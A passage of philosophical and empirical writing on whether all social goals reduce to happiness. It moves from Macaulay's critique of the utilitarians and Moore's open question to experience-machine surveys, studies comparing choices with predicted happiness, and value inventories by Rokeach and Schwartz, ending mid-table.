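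The utilitarians tried several replies. Their journal, the *Westminster Review*, first said that the word "ought" must refer to some interest or motive. Macaulay pointed out that, by this definition, telling people that they ought to pursue their greatest happiness is telling them that their greatest happiness is their greatest happiness. A few months later the journal argued that individuals do best for themselves in the long run by pursuing the happiness of all. This claim is not a tautology, but it is false. Macaulay wrote that the principle was false if unlimited and would be barren if properly limited. He gave the example of a thief who, on the eve of his hanging, is offered escape and a passage to America by a corrupt turnkey. Society would be better off if the thief raised the alarm, but the thief plainly would not.

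James Mill had fallen out with the editors of the *Westminster Review* and did not reply there. Liberty Matters' *Two James Mill Myths, Part II* (2014) shows that he replied in an 1835 book attacking another critic, but describes the reply as a bad-tempered repetition of the original essay. According to Leslie Stephen's *The English Utilitarians* (1900), Mill's defence was essentially that he had described how human motives would work if nothing checked them. The *Westminster Review* had already made this defence, and Macaulay had answered that a ball would roll for ever if nothing checked it, but real balls stop after a few yards, and a useful theory of government has to estimate the checks.

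John Stuart Mill conceded far more than his father had. In *A System of Logic* (1843) he observed that Bentham called anything a person likes an "interest", so the doctrine that interest governs action might mean only that people's wishes determine their actions. In that sense, he admitted, it supports none of the political conclusions the utilitarians drew from it. He therefore took "interest" to mean private or worldly interest, and claimed only that it governs the majority of any large group in most of what they do. This weaker claim might be enough for politics, which mainly concerns groups such as parliaments and aristocracies, but he found that it still left out too much, because rulers also act on the habits and feelings of their own class and community, and on traditions inherited from earlier rulers. He regretted that able thinkers had presented a good argument for parliamentary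 reform as a complete theory of government. He also rejected Macaulay's reliance on experience alone, and Liberty Fund's *Mill's System of Logic* quotes his complaint that it would have excluded Newton and Laplace from physics.

### Rawls on a single dominant end

The American philosopher John Rawls considered the same difficulty for one person deciding how to live. People have many conflicting aims. It would be convenient if one of them were *dominant*, meaning that all the others mattered only as means to it. According to the blog Kant International (2012), this is attractive because deliberating would become a sophisticated kind of instrumental reasoning, as in the collapse claim, and people would have a method of choice that they could always follow.

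Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice*, denies that happiness can settle which aims to pursue. On his account, people are happy when they are succeeding in a sensible plan of life and can reasonably expect to go on succeeding. A woman's plan might include bringing up her children, playing the viola and working for a political party. Her happiness consists in all of this going well, and is not a separate goal that these activities serve. If a rehearsal clashes with a party meeting, telling her to choose whichever makes her happier doesn't help, because she is still deciding how much each matters to her.

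To be a dominant end, happiness has to be something more definite, and pleasant feeling is the usual candidate because it seems to come in amounts. Rawls thought that once pleasure is definite enough for people to calculate with, it is no longer plausible as the only thing a rational person would want. A person who cared for nothing else would seem as strange as one who cared only for power or money. The calculation would not be straightforward either, because a mild pleasure may last all day and an intense one a few minutes, and people have to weigh both against pain. Rawls mentioned Petrarch's remark that a thousand pleasures are not worth one pain, and observed that anyone who makes such a comparison relies on a standard more basic than pleasure or pain.

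A hedonist could fairly reply that people make these comparisons all the time, and that Rawls has only reported what strikes him as strange. Neither point shows that the method works, though. If people weigh pleasures by deciding which they care about more, the result depends on what they care about rather than on the amount of pleasure.

### Moore's open question

Suppose that people did agree on something definite, and that everyone wanted a life of pleasant feeling. Moore's *Principia Ethica* contains an argument that it would still make sense to ask whether this is good. It goes as follows:

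1. Suppose that "good" simply means "pleasant".
2. Then to ask whether pleasure is good is to ask whether pleasure is pleasant, and nobody who understands the words could be in doubt about that.
3. But people who understand the words perfectly well can be in doubt about whether pleasure is good.
4. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".

Moore thought that the same would happen with any other definition. His argument bears directly on the charge that the question about society is pointless if we replace "pleasant" with "what everyone wants". If "society should aim at it" meant "everyone wants it", a person who asked "everyone wants this, but should we aim at it?" would be confused, like someone who asks whether a bachelor is married. That person does not seem confused. Macaulay's joke about the greatest happiness being the greatest happiness relies on the same point. If the utilitarians define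 "ought" by people's interests, they can no longer use it to recommend anything.

Philosophers have found several weaknesses in Moore's argument. William Frankena objected in 1939 that it begs the question, because someone who believes that "good" means "pleasant" will deny that Moore's question is open, and Moore cannot assume that it is. A correct definition may also be far from obvious, so competent speakers can doubt it. The most influential objection is that goodness might turn out to be pleasure even if "good" and "pleasant" differ in meaning. Water turned out to be H₂O, although for centuries people who knew how to use the word "water" could have wondered whether it was.

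A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson also accepted that the question is open, but for a different reason. They held that people who call something good are expressing approval of it, not just describing it. Even a full description of a policy does not force the listener to approve of it, so the listener can always ask whether the policy is good.

The chemical comparison is probably the strongest objection to Moore, but it gives little help to someone who thinks that universal desire settles what society should do. Chemists could show that water was H₂O because H₂O explained what everyone already knew about water, such as how it boils and what it dissolves. A defender of happiness would similarly have to show that happiness explains people's settled judgements about what is good, including the judgement that promises matter even when breaking them would hurt nobody. That requires an ethical argument,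 which Mill leaves out when he moves from "desired" to "desirable".

The missing premise could be that society should aim at whatever all its members want. The premise is attractive and good for many purposes, but it is a claim about what ought to happen, and it has exceptions. Everyone in a town may want revenge on the next town. Every parent at a school may want their own child to come top of the class, but the school cannot aim at that for all of them. Everyone wants to be loved, but few people think the government should ensure it. Kant thought that a government that tried to make its subjects happy, as a father does with his children, would be the worst kind of despotism.

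The defender still has a practical answer. If nobody wants anything except happiness, nobody will seriously propose another aim, and a question that everyone would answer the same way is idle even if it makes sense. For example, I can sensibly ask whether I should go on breathing, but the question is idle. This is a good answer, but it depends on how complete the agreement is and on exactly what people agree about.

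### The broad sense and the narrow sense

Macaulay's objection to James Mill applies almost unchanged to the argument that all social goals come down to happiness. Nearly everyone wants happiness in the broad sense, but almost nothing about policy follows from this. Suppose a government must decide whether to close schools that teach in a minority language. Parents who want the language to survive and officials who want the children to get better jobs all want the children's lives to go well, so knowing that they share this aim does not help the government choose.

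If happiness is meant in the narrow sense of satisfaction with life, researchers could compare adults who went to the two kinds of school and say which group is more satisfied. Given a rule for combining the results for different people, the government would know which kind of school to choose. But the parents may not agree that happiness in this sense is what they want. They may think that a satisfied child who cannot talk to her grandmother has lost something that no questionnaire measures.

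The mistake to look out for is an argument that begins with the broad sense and ends with the narrow one:

1. Everyone wants happiness.
2. Closing the schools would produce the most happiness.
3. So closing the schools would give everyone what they want.

Step 1 is believable if "happiness" means whatever makes life go well, and researchers could establish step 2 if it means a score on a survey. The conclusion follows only if the word means the same thing in both steps.

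Even the broad sense rules out aims that would make nobody's life go better, such as preserving a wilderness that no one will ever visit or know about, or punishing a dying criminal when it will deter nobody. Some people do hold such aims, so not everyone agrees even on this. The broad sense may also support giving people things that are useful for almost any kind of life. Rawls called these primary goods, and they include basic liberties, opportunities, income and the social conditions of self-respect. A government could try to provide them without deciding what happiness is, but it would have to decide how much income makes up for how much liberty, and people with different ideas of a good life will want different answers.

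The best reply for a defender of happiness is that people disagree about the narrow sense only because they have not thought about it enough. If they knew the facts and had considered the alternatives carefully, they would recognise some definite state as what they had wanted all along. Something similar happened with temperature. People once judged how hot things were by touch and often disagreed, but they now accept the thermometer even when its reading differs from what they feel. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a similar test for desires. He counted a desire as rational if the person would still have it after repeatedly and vividly facing all the relevant information. Parents who learned in detail how both groups of children had turned out might no longer mind about the language.

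To show that people would agree, a researcher would first have to define happiness in the narrow sense, say as satisfaction with life, and keep to that definition. Otherwise the researcher could save the claim from any objection by widening the word. The researcher would then have to ask people who start with different ideas of a good life, such as a monk, a property developer and a mother of five, to consider cases in which satisfaction conflicts with freedom, truth or loyalty. They would all need the same information about the results. If most of them came to prefer the satisfying option, and still did so a year later and with a different interviewer, that would support the claim. It would count against the claim if they understood each other better but disagreed as much as before.

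The researcher would also have to say in advance what counts as enough reflection. If anyone who still wants the language to survive has by definition not reflected enough, then the claim that everyone would agree after reflection is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about what people want.

Philosophers have reflected on happiness for longer than most people, yet they remain divided. Some think a good life consists in pleasure, some think it consists in getting what one wants, and others list several goods, including knowledge and friendship. Their division is some evidence that reflection doesn't bring agreement, but it isn't decisive, because their profession partly rewards disagreement and few of them have had the evidence about how different lives turn out.

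A defender might claim only that most people want happiness alone, much as John Stuart Mill claimed only that most rulers mostly follow their own interest. A weaker claim like this is reasonable in a forecast, where a few exceptions do little harm, but it works less well here. If nine parents in ten come to care only about how satisfied the children will be, the government can predict that closing the schools will be popular. The tenth parent still wants something else, and more research into satisfaction will not answer her objection.

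## Experiments on whether people choose what they think will make them happiest

Researchers can try to count the people who, like the tenth parent, want something besides satisfaction. One way is to offer people as much happiness as they want if they give up something else, and see whether they accept. The American philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known offer of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would think and feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Nozick asked whether they should plug in for life, and he expected most people to say no.

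### The experience machine

People who refuse to plug in seem to want something the machine cannot supply, such as having really written the novel, since anyone who wanted only pleasant feeling would have every reason to accept. Refusals therefore count against the reduction claim, but only for happiness in the narrow sense. People who refuse can consistently say that a life in a tank would go badly for them however good it felt, in which case they are still pursuing happiness in the broad sense.

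The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that philosophers have mostly used the machine to argue against hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasures and pains make a life good or bad for the person living it. That argument has to infer what is good for people from what they prefer. A test of whether all social goals come down to happiness can skip that step, but it still matters why people refuse the machine.

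Most people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the scenario to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of them, about 84 percent, preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018) got 71 percent with a shorter version. Weijers also asked the students for their reasons. About a third of those who refused had not accepted the scenario as described. Some, for example, worried that the machine would break down. Another 9 percent thought it would be depressing to come out of the tank every two years, as people do in Nozick's first version. Students who refused for either reason may still care only about pleasure.

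Silverstein, a defender of hedonism, argued in 2000 that the desire for pleasure shapes all other desires, including the wish to stay in reality rather than enter an experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that most people knowingly choose the less pleasant option, so Silverstein must rely on an unconscious desire that nobody has shown to exist. A more plausible, weaker version is that people refuse the machine because the thought of climbing into its tank is unpleasant now. People often avoid a small unpleasantness even when doing so harms them much more later, as when they put off going to the dentist.

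In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario by asking students to imagine learning from a reliable source that they had been living in such a machine all along and could now leave it. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 percent of those told nothing about their real lives wanted to leave, compared with 13 percent of those told they were really in a maximum security prison and 50 percent of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

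If five people in six refuse the machine because they value reality, it is odd that only half would leave it for a comfortable real life. De Brigard attributes this to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. On this view, people are attached to the life they know, whether real or virtual. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still defends this explanation and adds people's dislike of risk as another factor.

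Some of the evidence for this bias is weak, since only 24 students answered the prison version. Another critic, Basil Smith, pointed out that people who leave the machine lose everyone they know, so some may stay for the sake of their relationships and not out of habit. Weijers accepts that this may exaggerate the bias but thinks some of it would remain.

Weijers then tried to write a scenario with no status quo. A stranger named Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for the rest of his life and will not remember choosing. About 54 percent of the students who read this version thought the machine would be best for Boris, compared with 16 percent who said they would plug themselves in under Nozick's version.

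The status quo probably explains only part of that difference. In an earlier round, 60 percent recommended the machine to a Boris who had lived half and half, and 48 percent to a Boris who had simply been offered a place. Chance could just about have produced that twelve-point gap. Choosing for somebody else also seems to matter. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr 2018) describes people who reject the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Philosophers were no more careful than anyone else. Among those who preferred reality, 46 percent of the philosophers and 39 percent of the laypeople had ignored or embellished some part of the story.

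Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that Weijers had made life in the machine far more enjoyable than Boris's real life. People who choose the machine for Boris may still value reality, just less than a large gain in pleasure. Rowland therefore rewrote the story to make both lives equally long and equally happy. Of 81 people asked online, 73 chose the real life.

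A person whose utility depends only on happiness would be indifferent between these two lives, so a crowd of such people should split about evenly. A split of 73 to 8 suggests that most people give some weight to reality itself. A hedonist could say that the participants did not believe the lives would be equally happy. Some clearly didn't, since most of the eight who chose the machine either said it would be safer or more pleasant or had ticked the wrong box. But most of the 73 wrote that reality matters in itself, and only one said it made no difference.

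Rowland's result shows that people give some weight to living in reality, and Weijers's suggests that a large gain in enjoyment often outweighs it, at least when they are judging a stranger's life. Both studies asked what would be best for Boris himself, so people who chose reality for him were treating it as part of a good life. They disagreed with hedonists about what happiness in the broad sense includes.

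### Sleep, salaries and apples

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, wrote 13 scenarios, most of them about everyday decisions such as choosing between jobs, and gave different sets of them to 2,699 Americans. The respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 people surveyed by telephone, and 633 students at Cornell University.

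In the main example, people choose between two jobs that are otherwise almost identical. One pays $80,000 a year and allows about seven and a half hours of sleep a night. The other pays $140,000 but requires unusual hours and allows only about six. Most respondents said which job they thought would give them a happier life as a whole and which they thought they would choose. In some versions, the first question was about feeling happier during a typical week or being more satisfied with life.

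Among the Denver patients, 87 percent chose the job they expected to be happier in. Another 12 percent expected to be happier in the job that allowed more sleep but chose the one that paid more, and 1 percent expected to be happier in the higher-paying job but chose the one with more sleep. Across the study, choice and predicted happiness matched 83 percent of the time on average.

Some of the mismatches must be slips, since people tick the wrong box or change their minds between two questions. But slips should go both ways, so they alone can't explain a ratio of twelve to one. As a check, Benjamin and colleagues included a choice between a free slice of apple and a free slice of orange, where they expected only enjoyment to matter. Mismatches there were rare and went both ways about equally. The percentages for the students' answers leave out those who expected to be equally happy either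 way.

| Choice | Chose what they expected to be happier with | Most common exception | Opposite exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95% | 3% expected more from the apple, took the orange | 2% |
| Concert or a friend's birthday dinner, after promising to go | 78% | 15% expected more from the concert, went to the dinner | 7% |
| Staying up with friends or going to bed | 77% | 17% expected more from bed, stayed up | 6% |
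| Sleep or a higher salary | 75% | 23% expected more from sleep, took the salary | 1% |
| Isolated, highly selective college or a sociable one | 75% | 22% expected more from the sociable one, chose the selective one | 3% |
| Interesting internship or a boring one that helps a career | 62% | 35% expected more from the interesting one, chose the boring one | 3% |

These exceptions don't all have the same cause. Students who stay up even though they predict they would be happier if they didn't may be giving in to temptation, while the students who go to the dinner have made a promise. To separate temptation from other motives, Benjamin and colleagues also asked many respondents which option they would *want themselves* to choose. The answer differed from the predicted choice in 28 percent of cases, but the main results held when the researchers left those cases out.

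The internship choice is harder for a defender of the reduction claim to explain. A third of the students would take the boring internship even though they expected the other to make them happier. They may be choosing it for the sake of happiness years later, although one version of the question asked about life as a whole. Many students explained such mismatches by contrasting short-lived happiness with long-term career success, and others mentioned the happiness of family and friends.

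### What the exceptions have in common

The Cornell students also rated each option on eleven considerations besides their own happiness. Benjamin and colleagues used regression to estimate how strongly each rating was associated with choice when the other ratings stayed the same. A one-point rise in predicted happiness, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a rise of 0.46 on the six-point scale for choice. The next largest figures were 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and for the family's happiness, and 0.06 for social status.

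Some of these motives are compatible with the claim that all social goals come down to happiness. A student who gives up some happiness for the family's sake still wants the family to be happy. The OECD includes a sense of purpose in its definition of subjective well-being, so a defender of the claim can count purpose as part of happiness. Social status and control over one's life are harder to count that way, and such control is close to what people mean by freedom.

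The 83 percent figure can be read in two ways. Benjamin and colleagues found that predicted happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice. It accounted for 38 percent of the variation in the students' answers, and adding the eleven other considerations raised this to only 41 percent. The result may reassure an economist who uses happiness surveys to estimate what people want. It also fits a loose form of the reduction claim, that people mostly want happiness.

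But most of the matches would occur even if people wanted several things. The job that makes someone happier often gives them more purpose and control too, in which case choosing it doesn't show which of these they wanted. And, as Butler's argument implies, a student who wants a career for its own sake may still predict that it will make her happier. A match supports the reduction claim only if the person wanted the option because they predicted it would make them happier.

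How often people choose against their own forecast of what will make them happier also depends on how much happiness they would have to give up. In one scenario, an artist chooses between a style that would bring fame only after death and one that pays better now. Some Denver patients answered it at three different salaries. On average, 12 percent chose against their forecast at any one salary, but 22 percent of those whose answers were consistent did so at one or more of the three. Many people in the study who always chose what they thought would make them happier might have chosen otherwise if a different amount of happiness had been at stake.

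The mismatch between choices and predicted happiness was also largest for the most important decisions. Benjamin and colleagues had asked other students to list their most important recent decisions and modelled four scenarios on them. In one of these, about an internship, predicted happiness explained 24 percent of the variation in choices, and the other considerations raised this to 37 percent. In the choice between an apple and an orange, the other considerations added almost nothing.

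One objection is that people who answer two similar questions in a row may think they ought to give different answers. The researchers therefore gave some people only one of the questions and compared the groups. About two-thirds of the gap remained.

At the end of the student survey, Benjamin and colleagues piloted a few questions about society. One asked students whether they would rather live in a world with or without the political and economic freedoms that women have gained, and in which world they would be happier. Most chose the world they expected to be happier in. Among the rest, significantly more chose the world with these freedoms while expecting to be happier without them than the reverse. The researchers asked because American women's average reported happiness has fallen since the 1970s, both in absolute terms and relative to men's, and few people conclude from this that the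 freedoms were a mistake. The pilot covered only students at one university, but the goal that some of them put ahead of happiness is plainly a social one.

### Weighing 136 aspects of life

An experiment that compares happiness with one other goal at a time can show that people want something besides happiness, but not how much they want it. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (working paper 2012, journal article 2014), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues estimated how much weight people give to many goals at once. They collected 136 aspects of life from philosophy, psychology and economics, including health, moral character, freedom of speech and the size of the economy, along with several measures of happiness.

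The 4,608 respondents were Americans who had joined an online survey panel. Each saw a series of paired options that differed in two, three, four or six aspects over the next four years. For example, Option 1 might be "much higher" on health and Option 2 "somewhat higher" on how often the person smiles or laughs. The instructions said the options were the same in every other way. Respondents said which option they preferred and how strongly.

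The theory behind the method is the utility function U from the first section, now with many entries. If *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the amounts of each aspect, a small change in a person's life changes utility by about

ΔU ≈ β₁Δ*w*₁ + β₂Δ*w*₂ + … + βₙΔ*w*ₙ

where each β is the weight of one aspect, the amount of utility that a little more of it adds. The researchers cannot see the weights, but they can infer them. Because a computer picked the aspects and the ratings at random, an aspect that people care about will pull their answers towards whichever option has more of it, whatever else happens to be on the screen.

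For decisions about one's own life, health had a weight of 0.42 and "how happy you feel" a weight of 0.26. If Option 1 were much better for health and Option 2 much better for feeling happy, the predicted answer would be 0.42 − 0.26 = 0.16 in favour of Option 1, on a scale where 1 is the strongest preference. This procedure produces weights without a single objective, although Layard and De Neve had argued that only a single objective can supply a government with weights.

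In personal decisions, the overall well-being of oneself and one's family ranked first, at 0.46, followed by the happiness of one's family, health, and being a good, moral person. Life satisfaction ranked 11th, how much of the time a person feels happy 31st, "how happy you feel" 39th, and the amount of pleasure in one's life 73rd. Items in the middle of the list are so close together that the difference between 31st and 39th is not meaningful, but the difference between the top few and pleasure is large. The first item is nearly a definition of happiness in the broad sense, while the items that describe a specific feeling rank well below it.

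Social status and power over other people ranked last, with negative weights, meaning that respondents preferred to have less of them. In the study of jobs and internships, status had helped to explain what students chose. People probably want status when it comes with a particular career but don't like to say so when a list names it directly. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that such answers show the preferences people would like to have. They think these preferences may be a better guide to what is good for people, but they are a worse guide to what people want.

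### Votes on a national policy

The same respondents also answered scenarios in which they and everyone else in the country were voting on a policy. The aspects now described people in general, such as "people's health", and 23 new ones described the whole nation or the world, such as trust between people. This gave 23,040 votes on 131 aspects. These votes are the closest these studies come to a direct test of social goals.

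| What the policy would increase | Weight |
|---|---|
| Freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power | 0.39 |
| People's options in life and their freedom to choose among them | 0.35 |
| People being good and living by their own values | 0.35 |
| The well-being of people and their families | 0.33 |
| People's sense that they are making a difference | 0.32 |
| People's freedom from being lied to or betrayed | 0.30 |
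| Society helping the poor and others who struggle | 0.30 |
| Freedom of speech and political participation | 0.29 |
| People's health | 0.29 |
| People's financial security | 0.28 |
| The nation being a just society | 0.25 |
| Equality of opportunity | 0.24 |
| People's physical safety | 0.24 |
| Low unemployment | 0.24 |
| How happy people feel | 0.23 |
| Low inflation | 0.19 |
| How satisfied people are with their lives | 0.18 |
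| Order and stability in society | 0.18 |
| Economic growth | 0.18 |
| Equality of income | 0.16 |
| Freedom of conscience and belief | 0.13 |
| Chances to join in meaningful ceremonies and celebrations | 0.11 |

Among the 108 items that appeared in both kinds of scenario, freedom to choose ranked 9th in personal decisions and 1st in policy votes, while life satisfaction ranked 11th and 53rd. "How happy you feel" ranked 39th and 24th. Each respondent cast only five policy votes, so the weights are less exact than those for personal decisions. The gap in weight between life satisfaction and freedom to choose is more than three times its margin of uncertainty, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between life satisfaction and feeling happy could easily be due to chance.

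Freedom and security rank near the top of the table, and these voters value opportunity more than equal incomes. Economic growth ranks much lower. Tradition hardly appears, perhaps because the list had no item for it. The closest item was ceremonies.

At first sight, this result refutes the claim that all social goals come down to happiness. Voters were supposed to assume that everything not shown on the screen, including happiness, stayed the same. People who wanted freedom only as a means to happiness would then give it no weight, since more freedom would make nobody happier.

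But the voters cannot have kept to the assumption, because low inflation has a weight of 0.19 and hardly anyone wants it for its own sake. They must have been thinking about what low inflation leads to, so they may also have been thinking about what freedom from corruption leads to. Benjamin and colleagues themselves say the instruction is hard to follow for the broader items on the list.

Some of the evidence survives this objection. If people wanted freedom only because it makes them happier, a policy that greatly increases freedom should appeal to them no more than the happiness they expect from it. But voters gave more weight to a large gain in freedom than to a large gain in happiness. Anyone who still thinks people want freedom only for the sake of happiness has to suppose that voters expected the gain in freedom to make people even happier than a policy described as making them feel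 "much" happier. Someone could believe this about reducing corruption in a badly run country. It would be strange to believe it about freedom of speech in the United States, though "much" is too vague to rule it out.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that voters would rather give other people more options than choose for them. They link this to the economist Amartya Sen's view that a society should be judged by what its members are able to do and be, and to Rawls's priority for basic rights. Such a voter might well choose happiness for herself but favor freedom when a choice affects others.

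Different groups of voters had highly similar weights in personal decisions, with correlations between pairs of groups of 0.86 to 0.91, where 1 would mean the same pattern. In policy votes, the correlation between liberals and conservatives was 0.60. Liberals ranked the condition of animals, nature and the environment 1st, while conservatives ranked it 113th. Conservatives ranked people's ability to have and raise children 8th, while liberals ranked it 111th. Some of these differences come from small samples, since each group cast only part of the votes. Even so, liberals and conservatives seem to want similar things for themselves but rather different things from the government.

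### Happiness against health

Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, had about 13,000 people in Britain and the United States choose between a life high in happiness but low in some other good and a life low in happiness but high in that good. The other goods were income, physical health, family, career success and education. On average, people preferred happiness to each of these except health.

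The British figures vary with whether happiness is described as life satisfaction, feeling happy or feeling that what one does is worthwhile. Between 57 and 67 percent chose the happier life over the richer one. The share choosing happiness was 59 to 69 percent against family, 62 to 72 percent against education and 71 to 82 percent against a career, but only 29 to 43 percent against health.

These results support the idea that happiness matters more to people than a career does. But about a fifth to a quarter of the British respondents picked the successful and unhappy life, and hardly anyone would have done so if people wanted a career only for the sake of happiness. Some respondents may not have believed that the lives described were possible, but only about 15 percent expressed doubt when the researchers asked, and respondents found the health choices no less credible than the others.

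The people in this study preferred feeling happy to being satisfied with life. But in the personal choices of Benjamin and colleagues' online survey, life satisfaction counted for more than feeling happy, and among their Denver patients it was the measure that best matched what people chose. Which kind of happiness people seem to want most therefore depends on how researchers ask. A defender of the reduction claim who picks one of them as the final aim will have to explain why some of these results favor the other.

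Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, returned to the choice between happiness and health, in which people had earlier favored health. They asked about 4,000 people, half in Britain and half in the United States, to choose between two equally long lives, one happy but in poor physical health and the other in excellent physical health but not happy. This time people split almost evenly. About 50 percent of the British and 54 percent of the Americans chose the happy life for themselves, and slightly more chose it for a friend.

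Respondents' own health mattered more to their choice than anything else the researchers measured. After adjusting for age, income and other differences, people who rated their physical health as poor were about 34 percentage points more likely to choose the happy life than people in excellent health. People over sixty were much less likely to choose it than people under thirty, and happier people were somewhat more likely to choose it. Adler and colleagues summed this up in the proverb of their title. Respondents leaned towards the life they already knew, as did the students who would stay in De Brigard's machine. Their answers are therefore weak evidence that either health or happiness is a fixed final aim.

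### Mistaken predictions of happiness

A defender of the reduction claim might answer all these studies by saying that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert collected much of the evidence for this in *Stumbling on Happiness* (2006). People who chase money and status that leave them no happier may still be aiming only at happiness but misjudging what will bring it. In the notation of the first section, their U would be about happiness and their P would be mistaken.

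This is a good reply to arguments from what people do in real life, but it does not answer experiments that compare people's choices with their own predictions of happiness. People who want only happiness will choose whatever they *expect* to make them happier, even if they are wrong. So a mistaken forecast cannot explain why some Denver patients took the better-paid job when they predicted that the other would make them happier.

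The psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues proposed that such cases could be mistakes, in which people give too much weight to things that sound rational, such as salaries and other numbers, and too little to how they will feel. This fits what Benjamin and colleagues found in all seven of their scenarios where one option offered more money, since more people chose the money than expected to be happier with it. On this account, people still ultimately aim at happiness but lose sight of it. Most respondents disagreed. When the students were asked about the mismatches between what they chose and what they expected to make them happier, only 7 percent called them a mistake, though 23 percent thought they would regret them.

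The choices were also hypothetical, so people may have described themselves as slightly better than they are. If that were the main distortion, we would expect them to overstate how much they value sleep, friends and family, but they leaned towards money. Real decisions are an imperfect guide too, because temptation, social pressure and bargaining within a family can all lead people to choose something other than what they want.

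In the 2021 study, Adler and colleagues used health to test the objection that people mispredict what will make them happy. Healthy people tend to assume that illness and disability make life miserable, but much research shows that people with such conditions often recover their earlier level of happiness. Before making their choices, a randomly selected half of the respondents read a short text explaining this. Anyone who wanted health only as a means to happiness should care less about it after learning that people can be happy without it. The Uehiro Centre's blogger proposed a similar test for material goods.

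Reading the text raised the share of Americans choosing the happy life for themselves by about seven points, and the share choosing it for a friend by six or seven points in both countries. The share of British respondents choosing it for themselves rose by about two points, which could be chance. Even after reading the text, about 48 percent of the British answers and 43 percent of the American ones favoured good health without happiness. Two short paragraphs may not be enough to change a lifelong belief about illness, and someone who had nursed a contented disabled parent might have answered differently. But respondents were told that the person in the happy life was happy, so they did not need to predict anything to choose it.

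## Surveys of values across countries and attempts to reduce them to a short list

Most people in these experiments were British or American, and they compared goals that the researchers had chosen. Other psychologists have collected long lists of things that people value, often in dozens of countries, and tried to work out how many separate aims lie behind them. If the reduction claim is true, they should find only one.

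### Laddering interviews

Some interviewers ask people the philosophers' chain of whys. The psychologist Dennis Hinkle devised the method in the 1960s to study how people see themselves and others. According to PCP-Net, an online encyclopaedia of the school of psychology that Hinkle belonged to, the interviewer asks why a person would rather fit one description than its opposite, and the "ladder" of answers usually ends with the person stating their values.

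Market researchers took the method over. Jonathan Gutman proposed in 1982 that shoppers choose products as means to valued states of being, such as happiness, security and accomplishment. Six years later Thomas Reynolds and Gutman published what became the standard guide to laddering. The interviewer finds a difference between products that matters to the person, and then keeps asking, "Why is that important to you?" One person in a study of salty snacks gave these answers:

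1. They preferred flavoured chips because of the strong taste.
2. They liked a strong taste because it made them eat less.
3. They wanted to eat less so as not to get fat.
4. Not getting fat would give them a better figure.
5. A better figure would give them more self-esteem.

In Gutman's theory, ladders run from a product's features through their consequences to values, so the ladder ends when the interviewer reaches self-esteem. An interviewer who kept asking might have heard that self-esteem makes life happier, or that it just matters.

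The ladders in Reynolds and Gutman's longer illustration, which is about wine coolers, end in four values: accomplishment, family, belonging and self-esteem. Happiness is not among them, although Gutman had named it as an example of an end. This is only weak evidence against the reduction claim, because analysts sort people's varied answers into a few dozen categories before they draw the ladders. One analyst may file "I'd feel good about myself" under self-esteem and another under happiness.

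Like the philosophers' questions, these interviews steer people towards talking about consequences. When someone runs out of answers, Reynolds and Gutman suggest asking what it would be like to lack the thing being discussed, which brings out what having it leads to.

People's reasons may not form ladders. In *A hard look at hard laddering*, Phillips and Reynolds (2009) reviewed studies of whether people's answers have the hierarchical order the theory assumes. They concluded that the results are less ambiguous when interviews meet the method's basic assumptions. Most of these interviews also start from things like snacks and cars, which few people want for their own sake. Someone asked about freedom of speech might run out of reasons much sooner.

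### Rokeach's two lists

In *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), the American social psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to list the basic values people hold and settled on 36. He called 18 of them *terminal values*, meaning desirable states of existence, including freedom, equality, national security, salvation, pleasure and happiness. The other 18 are *instrumental values*, meaning desirable ways of behaving, such as being honest, ambitious, obedient or polite. Survey respondents rank the values in each list by their importance as guiding principles in their lives.

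In 1968 interviewers gave the lists to 1,409 American adults. Both men and women put a world at peace first, family security second and freedom third. Happiness, defined on the questionnaire as contentedness, came fifth for both sexes. Pleasure came 17th for men and 16th for women.

These Americans ranked peace and freedom above happiness, but they may still have wanted them only for the sake of happiness. People may rank something highly because a lot depends on it or because it is under threat, and the United States was at war in Vietnam. A diabetic may call insulin the most important thing in her life without wanting it for itself.

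Rokeach divided values into ways of behaving and states of affairs, which is different from the division between means and final aims that his labels suggest. Many people want to be honest for its own sake, although honesty is a way of behaving. National security is a state of affairs, but a father may want it only because it protects his children.

Rokeach also proposed his own reduction, in which political ideologies differ mainly in how highly they rank freedom and equality. He counted favorable mentions of 17 terminal values in samples of political writing. Freedom came first and equality second in the work of socialist writers. In a book by the American conservative Barry Goldwater, freedom came first and equality 16th. Equality came first and freedom last in Lenin's writing. In Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, freedom was 16th and equality 17th. Rokeach had picked authors who were likely to fit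 the theory, so the result is more an illustration than a test. It also doesn't show whether Lenin wanted equality for its own sake or because he thought it would make workers happier.

### Schwartz's circle

The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz built on Rokeach's survey and in 1992 published results from 20 countries. Respondents rate 56 or 57 items, each with a short explanation, "as a guiding principle in my life", from 7 for supreme importance to 0 for no importance, with −1 for anything that goes against their values. Because they rate the items instead of ranking them, they can give several the highest rating.

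Schwartz reasoned that every society has to meet people's biological needs, coordinate their actions, and help its groups survive. He derived ten broad values from these requirements.

| Value | What it covers | Examples from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | Freedom, creativity |
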